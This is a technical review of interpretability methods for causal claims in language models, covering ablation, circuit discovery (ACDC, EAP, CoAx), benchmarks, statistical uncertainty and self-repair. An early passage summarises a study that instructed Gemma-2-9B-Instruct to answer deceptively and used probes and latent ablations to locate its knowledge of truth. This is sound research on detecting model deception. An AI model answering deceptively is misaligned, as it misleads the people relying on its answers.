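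Observation can narrow thousands of latents down to a few worth editing, and Guo and colleagues accept that discovery statistics remain useful for this. Saving computation is a weaker reason to start with observation when gradients are available, since one backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of every latent. Automated circuit discovery also selects components by their effects from the start. But gradients can be misleading too, and there is evidence that observational data can identify latents with large effects.

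In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish true statements from false ones. The researchers chose sets of 16 SAE latents in several ways, ablated them, and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

Latents whose directions aligned best with the probe's flipped 6.1% of answers, and random latents flipped 0.8%. Latents that ranked highly for both alignment and gradient flipped 12.1%, and a larger set of 54 such latents flipped 27%. The best set of 16 was selected by both alignment with the probe and activity on the prompts. It flipped 17.6%, almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%), although the selection used no information about effects on the output. The poor results for alignment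 alone are therefore not evidence against observational methods in general.

The latents with the steepest gradients flipped only 5.4%. This appears to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, but the two studies used gradients differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by gradient size alone, so a latent that was almost never active could rank highly even though removing it would change little. Ablation attribution avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the latent's activation.

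Observational methods also describe behaviour on natural inputs, so they avoid the unnatural states that Bleher warned about. Suppose the network in the opening example also has a unit that adds ReLU(C − D − 0.5) to the output. On every natural prompt C = D, so the unit is zero, and the gradient with respect to C is zero too. But raising C by 2 activates the unit and raises Y by 1.5. A researcher who made this edit might conclude that C drives the output, even though the unit is never active on a natural prompt.

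*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate hidden pathways like the one through C. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a pathway can produce the behaviour the researcher expected. There is no simple way to check for this in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason.

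The result of an ablation can also depend on how researchers trained the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word or its variants. Ablating them significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. An ablation may therefore have little lasting effect because other latents carry the same information, rather than because the model doesn't use it.

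### Stating the assumptions behind causal claims

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should say more clearly what their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

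1. If activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer.
2. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested.
3. If the model complied with a particular harmful prompt, a researcher can ask whether a different activation would have made it refuse that same prompt.

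Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A blanket search on recorded activations provides evidence at the first level, and the ablations by Guo and colleagues provide it at the second. Joshi and colleagues describe third-level claims as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for a single edit. Because the network is deterministic, researchers can rerun the prompt with one activation changed and see the result. Showing that a component is the only mechanism for a behaviour is much harder, because it requires ruling out every alternative.

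In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 99 of 185 claims (53.5%) could suggest stronger evidence than the method provided. A typical example is saying that a model "encodes" a concept when a probe has shown only that the concept can be decoded. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. The share drops to 47% if common phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as overstatements. The study measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were correct.

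Responding to researchers who argue that causal explanations are unnecessary if a method works on well-chosen practical tasks, Joshi and colleagues say that success on a test task carries over to new conditions only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. For example, the copy C predicts Y very well on the original prompts but would become useless on new prompts where C and D differ.

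In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers should state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The proposal is modelled on economics, where researchers normally state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion.

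Lin and Liu's audit found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper had such a section. A smaller audit gives better evidence: one coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, although six papers discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, so neither audit measures how common the omission is across the field.

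They also answer several objections. One is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Another is that it is too early for formal requirements, and they reply that researchers need only state what their methods already assume. They concede that the new sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from checklists.

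In the opening example, a researcher who claimed that C drives the output would have to list the assumption that no other latent duplicates C. Finding that raising C doesn't change Y would then refute the claim.

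## Automated circuit discovery: removing connections by intervention

Editing latents one at a time measures their separate effects but does not show which parts of a network are together enough to produce a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm for finding such a set. It starts with the whole network and tries removing each connection in turn, keeping those whose removal noticeably changes the output. This resembles the shrinking phase of Grow-Shrink but uses interventions instead of independence tests.

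### How ACDC works

The nodes of ACDC's graph are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Each node has a separate connection to every later component through the residual stream. ACDC cuts the connection from w to v by replacing w's contribution to v's input, while the other components still receive w's normal output.

The replacement value comes from a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original but lacks the information the task needs. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model should complete "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". A corrupted version uses three different names, so neither of the first two is the right answer.

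ACDC takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Let H be the set of all connections, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, temporarily cut one incoming connection. Run the network on the original prompts, with corrupted values in every connection cut so far.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of the cut model, averaged over the prompts. This is zero when the two distributions are identical.
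5. If the cut raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
6. Repeat for every incoming connection of every node, and return H.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. One was GPT-2 small's circuit for the Greater-Than task, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the manual circuit and covered all five of its component types. But the manual circuit, as the researchers coded it, has 262 connections, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

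On IOI, ACDC kept nine of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, all of them among the 26 in the manual circuit. With a threshold about 14 times lower, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections. The resulting circuit included heads that push the output away from the correct answer, which the first run had missed, but also several heads that the manual circuit lacks. Conmy and colleagues expect the manual circuits themselves to contain some unnecessary connections and omit some important ones.

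The results also depended heavily on the measure and replacement value. Over a range of thresholds, ACDC's area under the ROC curve for Greater-Than was 0.853 with the KL divergence but 0.461, slightly worse than chance, with the task's own measure of success. The 68-connection result used the task's own measure at a single threshold. On a tiny transformer built to reverse lists, ACDC scored 0.200 with corrupted prompts and 1.000 when it replaced activations with zeros.

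### Comparison with Grow-Shrink

| | Grow-Shrink's shrinking phase | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | variables added in the growing phase | every connection |
| Removes a candidate if | it is independent of T given the rest of S | cutting it raises the KL divergence by less than τ |
| Other candidates | conditioned on | left to respond to the cut |
| Threshold | statistical significance | size of the effect |
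| Number of passes | repeats until nothing can be removed | one |
| Returns | a set of variables | a graph leading to the output |

Grow-Shrink's test would weaken if it conditioned on thousands of variables, but ACDC can leave thousands of other connections intact without weakening its test, so it needs no growing phase.

The result depends on how a method treats the other candidates. In the five-variable example, where A → B → T ← C and T → D ← E, Grow-Shrink returned {B, C, D, E}. If T is the output and τ is small, ACDC keeps A → B, B → T and C → T. It keeps A → B because cutting that connection changes B, which changes T, even though B screens off A from T. It deletes the connections to D because they have no effect on T. ACDC finds the output's causes, including indirect ones, rather than the variables that are most informative about it.

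The order in which ACDC visits connections can determine which ones it keeps. Suppose 20 connections all push the output in the same direction by the same amount, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the total shift. If the first cut raises the divergence by 0.001, the next five would raise it by 0.003, 0.005, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011. With τ = 0.01, ACDC deletes the first five connections it visits and keeps the other 15, although all 20 are equally important. In experiments on a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting the heads within each layer in increasing order of their index, although the index is an arbitrary label.

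Instead of causal faithfulness, ACDC assumes that cutting any connection that matters will raise the average divergence on the chosen prompts by at least τ, given the cuts already made. It does not need to assume there are no hidden common causes, because cutting a connection isolates that connection's effect. But the corrupted prompt must change the value the connection carries. In two small transformers built to run known programs, ACDC missed every component that depended only on token position until the researchers randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs.

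### A two-input OR gate

The assumption also fails when either of two inputs is enough on its own to produce the output. Let Y be 1 if A or B is 1, which a network can compute as Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). Both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Step | A | B | Y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Cut A | 0 | 1 | 1 | delete A |
| Cut B as well | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep B |

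ACDC returns only B, or only A if it visits B first. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer. The circuit with B alone reproduces Y perfectly on this prompt, so testing its faithfulness would not reveal that A is missing. But a researcher who ablated B in the full network, expecting Y to change, would see no effect. GPT-2 small's backup heads cause a similar problem.

If A and B were independent fair coins, Grow-Shrink would keep both, because A determines Y whenever B is 0. If A and B were always equal, it would keep only one. The second case applies to ACDC here because the corruption switches both inputs off together.

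In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine cutting connections with the reverse experiment, which starts from the corrupted run and restores original values. The table shows how Y responds to changing A alone.

| Gate | Cut A in the original run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| A and B | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
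| A + B | falls from 2 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only cutting finds it, an OR gate if only restoring finds it, and a sum if both do. Because ACDC cuts connections in sequence, it keeps one input of each OR gate, and that input appears in both results and looks like part of a sum. Testing each connection with all the others intact avoids this. In experiments on language models, they found that OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes for different functions that were all necessary.

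### Gradients and sparse feature circuits

Testing 32,923 connections on 50 prompts takes about 1.6 million model runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced later in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. It uses the same first-order approximation as Guo and colleagues' attributions, multiplying each change by the slope of the output. EAP scores every connection with the others intact, so the order in which connections are tested no longer affects the scores.

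In the OR gate, however, the slope is zero when both inputs are 1, so EAP gives both a score of zero. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the original and corrupted inputs. As A and B fall together from 1 to 0, the slope is zero for the first half and 1 for the second half. Each input therefore gets half the total effect, and EAP-IG finds both.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied these approximations to SAE latents. They rewrote the network so that its nodes were the latents and reconstruction errors at each token position, estimated every node's effect, and kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold. They then selected connections in the same way. Because the errors are nodes, they are not hidden variables here, whereas they were in the Pythia-70M knockoff study.

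To measure circuit faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value and calculated

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m measures the preference for the correct verb form, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half took about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons. This comparison favours the feature circuits because each error node is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely, so the latents alone were not enough.

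They also examined small circuits for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". In both models, one set of latents detected whether the subject was plural and promoted a matching verb. Another set detected the end of the clause and carried this information past "the teacher". The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour remained unexplained.

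### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set up a public leaderboard for circuit discovery. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition that used it. The scores below measure how far a method's circuits are from a faithfulness of 1, averaged over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the network, so zero is best. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions.

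| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Circuits found by gradient methods nearly match the full model on IOI but do worse on the science questions, where EAP-IG's extra computation did not improve results. One competition entry resampled the training data and discarded connections whose effects kept changing sign. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP scored 0.09. As in the OR gate example, a circuit can get a perfect score while leaving out a real cause.

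Newer methods still often use GPT-2 small. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks heads by a spectral analysis of gradients. Its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head IOI circuit, as do EAP-IG's. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose which connections to remove. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found circuits for new ones without a fresh search. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines discovery, evaluation and editing in one toolkit for models with billions of parameters.

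A more basic problem is that a model may solve different examples of one task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that existing methods can merge these mechanisms into a single circuit, and proposes grouping the prompts first. This grouping serves the same purpose as stratifying by prompt type before an independence test, except that the groups come from the data.

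### Statistical uncertainty in interventions

Intervening on a connection measures its exact effect on one prompt, but a circuit is supposed to describe the network's behavior across many prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

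They then resampled the prompts and repeated the search. On average, two of the resulting circuits had in common 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Changing the method's settings sometimes reduced the overlap to below 10%. But some of the most extreme cases are hard to interpret. The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor circuits to begin with.

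Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on random subsets of the data and leaves undecided any component whose membership is uncertain. It can then guarantee that a limited number of changes to the dataset would not alter the circuit. A stable circuit can still be incorrect, because an algorithm that always visits A first in the OR gate will always omit A.

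Researchers also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the evidence looks good enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so researchers can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

Asiaee tested this on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by restoring a circuit's original activations during a corrupted run and measuring how much of the correct behaviour returned. A 13-head circuit recovered 97%. A method that adapts to the variance needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while a simpler method needed 1,875. A three-head circuit recovered 96% and needed 110 prompts. These three heads act late in the calculation, and their restored outputs already contain the results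 of earlier heads' work, so we can't conclude from this result that the other ten heads are unimportant.

Searching through many connections requires a further correction. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires 738 prompts to estimate one average to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. Estimating 32,923 averages to the same precision and overall confidence requires about 2,820 prompts. This calculation assumes a fixed list of interventions, whereas ACDC chooses each cut based on earlier results.

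The guarantee covers only the specified measure and interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small image classifier by swapping its internal values between images. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

### The proposed NOTEARS and PC test

One could compare ACDC directly with a constraint-based algorithm by running both on the same model. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, the documentation for a set of circuit-analysis scripts, proposes learning a graph from recorded activations and scoring it against a known circuit. The score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of connections that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn one graph into the other. The documentation counts a distance below five as a success.

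NOTEARS finds the whole graph by optimisation. If X contains one column of activations per component, it looks for weights W that minimise

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁,

subject to a constraint that rules out cycles. The first term measures how well the components predict one another, and the second favours graphs with few connections. PC instead uses conditional independence tests, and the Tetrad manual's *PC — Peter–Clark Algorithm* lists its assumptions as no cycles, no hidden common causes, the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness.

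In May 2026, the documentation described the PC script as an unimplemented stub. It is unclear whether anyone has written it since. The planned command used a 1% significance level and 40 prompts, far too few for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The table shows the smallest partial correlation that a Fisher z test could find significant.

| Heads conditioned on | 40 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
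| 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 142 | impossible | 0.09 |

With 40 prompts, even an unconditional test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. PC tests each pair repeatedly and deletes the connection after a single finding of independence, so it would lose many real connections. Among the 10,296 pairs of heads, about 100 unrelated pairs would also appear dependent in the first test by chance. NOTEARS would choose connections based more on its penalty than on the data, because 40 linearly independent columns can exactly reproduce any other column over 40 prompts.

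Collecting more prompts is easy, since MIB's training set for IOI has 10,000. The order of the layers fixes the direction of every possible connection and rules out connections within the 792 pairs of heads that share a layer. But each head outputs a vector, so the researcher must first choose one number to represent it, and more data would not remove the exact dependences between components.

The closest experiment so far, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used a method called CircuitLasso. It uses the same kind of penalised regression as NOTEARS, but predicts each component only from earlier ones, so it needs no constraint against cycles. Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 cases from InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. The circuits it found were on average 3.16 edits from the correct ones, compared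 with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP, and it took a third of EAP-IG's time. Missed connections made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors.

This is better than the failures of causal faithfulness might suggest, but 16 of the 17 cases were synthetic. Matching the connections of a known circuit is also easier than predicting the size of an intervention's effect, which observational data do not determine. Yin and colleagues do not claim to recover exact causal effects. They acknowledge that the residual stream and the SAE's reconstruction error leave hidden causes, and that the regression errors come from fitting straight lines to a deterministic network, not from independent noise.

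Researchers applied CircuitLasso to SAE latents in GPT-2 small, and it linked a latent for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They attribute this link to the two concepts often appearing in the same sentences. ACDC's test could check the link directly by replacing the first latent's contribution to the second and seeing whether the output changes. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests developing methods that infer the graph from both recorded activations and interventions.

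## Backup and opposing heads in GPT-2 small, where effects cancel

A cause can look independent of its effect if two routes of influence cancel. Suppose X, Z and Y follow these equations, where each ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1:

- X = ε₁
- Z = 0.8X + ε₂
- Y = 0.5Z − 0.4X + ε₃

X affects Y directly with a coefficient of −0.4, and through Z with a coefficient of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These effects add up to zero, so X ⟂ Y even though X causes Y along both paths, which violates causal faithfulness. Setting X to a new value doesn't change the average of Y either.

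The PC algorithm would delete the arrow between X and Y. Because X and Y are independent but become dependent given Z, it would also treat Z as a collider and wrongly conclude that Y causes Z.

Grow-Shrink and IAMB do better and return the correct boundary, {X, Z}. Z enters the working set because Y depends on it, and X then enters because its partial correlation with Y given Z is −0.30. They would miss X only if Z were not among the candidates, for example if all the candidates came from the same layer as X.

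Even approximate cancellation can make the dependence between X and Y hard to detect. If the direct coefficient is −0.38, the correlation between X and Y is 0.018. A test at the 5% level needs about 24,500 independent samples to detect that correlation with 80% power. If the test conditions on Z, fewer than 100 samples are enough.

### Near-cancellation with random weights

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens by chance. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved this for discrete variables, extending the result of Spirtes and colleagues for linear Gaussian models. An independence that the graph does not imply can hold only if the parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation. If a, b and c are the weights of X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y, the equation for X ⟂ Y is

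ab + c = 0.

Its solutions form a surface, which has no volume in the three-dimensional space of weights. A graph has only finitely many equations of this kind, so weights drawn from any smooth distribution have zero probability of satisfying any of them.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian networks are typically faithful*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) prove a related result without assuming a linear or discrete model. They show that every unfaithful distribution that fits a graph has faithful distributions arbitrarily close to it.

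But a faithful distribution can be very close to an unfaithful one, and a finite sample may not distinguish them. Meek suggested that these near violations were the more interesting problem for learning from data. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near violations are. They generated random linear graphs with ten variables, each with two neighbours on average, and drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. In each graph they looked for the smallest partial correlation between variables not d-separated. The last column of the table gives the sample size needed to detect a correlation at the threshold, with the same power and error rate as before.

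| Threshold | Graphs with a partial correlation below it | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 800 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | about 78,500 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 7.8 million |

Larger weights help in a tree, where only one route joins any two variables, but not in a graph with many parallel routes that can offset each other. Uhler and colleagues prove that when one variable reaches another through eight parallel intermediates, at least 64% of weight settings produce a partial correlation below 0.001. Excluding weights close to zero made almost no difference in their simulations of these graphs. Transformers have many parallel routes through the residual stream.

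Casanellas, Petrović and Uhler point out in *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) that in the worst case the sample size must grow exponentially with the number of variables. That would rule out most searches over thousands of latents.

A blanket search in a neural network should be easier than the problem Uhler and colleagues analyze. They count a graph as a failure if the effects between any two variables nearly cancel under any conditioning set, whereas a search for one boundary runs only some of those tests. They also note that cancellation stops mattering if the causal order is known, and a network's layers largely determine that order. In the example, one would then test X and Y given Z.

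However, training can make exact cancellation more likely than it is under random weights, where its probability is zero. Suppose the correct output does not depend on X, and training adjusts only c. The expected squared error then includes the term (ab + c)², so gradient descent moves c from any starting value towards −ab, where the effects cancel. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, c ends at −0.4.

### Erasure and self-repair

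Cancellation can also hide a component from interventions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain how with two toy models. An input u sets x = u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f stands for a later component. In the erasure model, f = −x, so f always subtracts what x has added. In the self-repair model, f is 0 as long as x = u, and otherwise f = u.

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
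|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 0 | u |
| Output when x is set to 0 | 0 | u |
| Observed relation between x and y | none | always equal |
| Effect of ablating x | none | none |
| Effect of ablating x with f held at its normal value | −u | −u |

Under erasure, neither observing x nor ablating it shows an effect. When self-repair occurs, x predicts the output perfectly, but ablating it doesn't change the output. A researcher who found x with a blanket search and then ablated it would probably mistake it for a feature like the copied latent C, which predicted the output without affecting it.

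The last row gives the direct effect of x, which is the change in the output when x changes but later components keep their normal values. This distinguishes x from a component that plays no part in producing the output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how later components respond to the change.

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the most likely token. Late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lowered that token's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

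It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. One earlier suggestion was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this.

### The indirect-object circuit

Self-repair is easiest to study in the indirect-object circuit, because researchers have labelled its parts individually. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small chooses "Ann" over "Tom" in the sentence about passing the salt. The circuit has three steps:

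1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads, which now attend mostly to "Ann", copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues also found heads that do not fit this sequence. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is hedging that limits the training loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers normally contribute little to copying the name, but they start copying it when the regular name movers are ablated.

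The name movers and negative name movers are also recognisable from their weights, without running the model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It also found that each of these five heads implements many other relations, so "name mover" describes only what a head does in this task.

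### Ablating heads after removing the name movers

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measures how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57 on average. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, while the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution to it rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

To confirm that this rise supports the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could respond, making the drop about three times as large.

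Their method, called CoAx, looks for such heads by ablating each candidate twice:

1. Choose a primary set to remove, in this case the three name movers.
2. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure the change in the output.
3. Remove the primary set, ablate the same candidate, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

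If v is the vector of changes in the logits and p contains the intact model's next-token probabilities, the size of a change on one prompt is

Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average change weighted by p. CoAx averages this over prompts. Subtracting v̄ matters because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method doesn't need to know which name is correct.

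Removing the name movers leaves 141 candidate heads. The table shows how well several scores distinguish the eight known backups from the other 133, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
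| CoAx | 0.941 |

The third score does worse than CoAx because it also gives high ranks to heads that already mattered in the intact model. Subtracting each head's effect in that model leaves only the increase.

The same heads matter more specifically when the name movers are removed, not after any serious damage to the circuit. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, loss of margin and overall change to the output. Removing the 16 best matches gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

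They also ruled out rescaling as a simpler explanation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component, so removing one head could change the apparent contribution of every later head. When they kept the scaling factors at their normal values, the AUC rose to 0.983.

The comparison favours CoAx because CoAx ablates the name movers, which is also how Wang and colleagues identified the backups. It therefore partly reproduces the definition of the labels. The results beyond this circuit are more modest. In twelve tests on four types of head, CoAx's ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the heads CoAx selected to an incomplete circuit always helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the next-ranked induction heads in only five.

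### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail completely. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. Two other heads, b and n, both have activation 1, and ablation sets an activation to 0. The output is

y = q + (1 − q)b.

The head n does not appear in the equation, so it is irrelevant. The head b is a perfect backup.

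| | Output | Output after ablating b | Output after ablating n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary set present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary set removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and ablating either one changes nothing. Their gradients are also the same, because the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero when q = 1. Any score based only on these three measurements therefore gives b and n the same value. CoAx distinguishes them because b's effect grows from 0 to 1 while n's stays at 0.

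The equation describes an OR gate, like the one from which ACDC deletes an input. It is symmetric in q and b, so the measurements don't show which input is the primary and which is the backup. The researcher has to supply that information to CoAx, and in GPT-2 small it came from years of earlier work on the circuit.

The proof rules out only scores that measure one head at a time. Ablating every pair of heads would reveal b, but GPT-2 small has about 10,000 pairs. CoAx needs only 284 evaluations because it tests every candidate against the same set.

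### Compensation as a constant opposing effect

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, so ablation only removes what they were opposing and doesn't switch anything on.

An ablation tests only one replacement value, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

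(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

The dose, λ, sets the component's value. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it has the average of the two.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the dose varies from prompt to prompt. If a is 3 and a′ is −1, setting the component to zero is a dose of −0.5, which removes the signal and partly reverses it. If a′ is 1 instead, it is a dose of −2, well beyond a complete swap. "Removing" a component may therefore mean quite different changes in two different studies.

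At each dose, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct answer. They did this by replacing r's activation with its value on the partner prompt and recording how far the margin fell. They report that this contribution approximately follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

for doses between −1 and 1. The constant "own" is the part of r's contribution that does not depend on the dosed component. The slope γ says how r responds to that component. If γ is positive, r passes the signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, r's contribution rises as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

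One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and an average constant of −0.22. In the intact model it contributes −0.22 − 0.73 = −0.95, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes −0.22 at dose 0 and +0.51 at dose −1. Someone who compared only −0.95 and +0.51 might conclude that the neuron had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, although the slope never changed.

The main experiment used true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct answer, and the experiment applied the doses to these neurons. The later components were 81 neurons and other directions whose weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "wrong". Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive.

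Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. But a quadratic curve fitted to the same three doses predicted those contributions considerably better. The response is therefore smooth and nearly linear.

There is some evidence that the slopes come from fixed connections in the model. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction it reads from the residual stream with the direction the dosed neuron writes. Components with closer alignment tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But alignment predicted a component's effect in the intact model about as well, so these correlations are not specific evidence about compensation.

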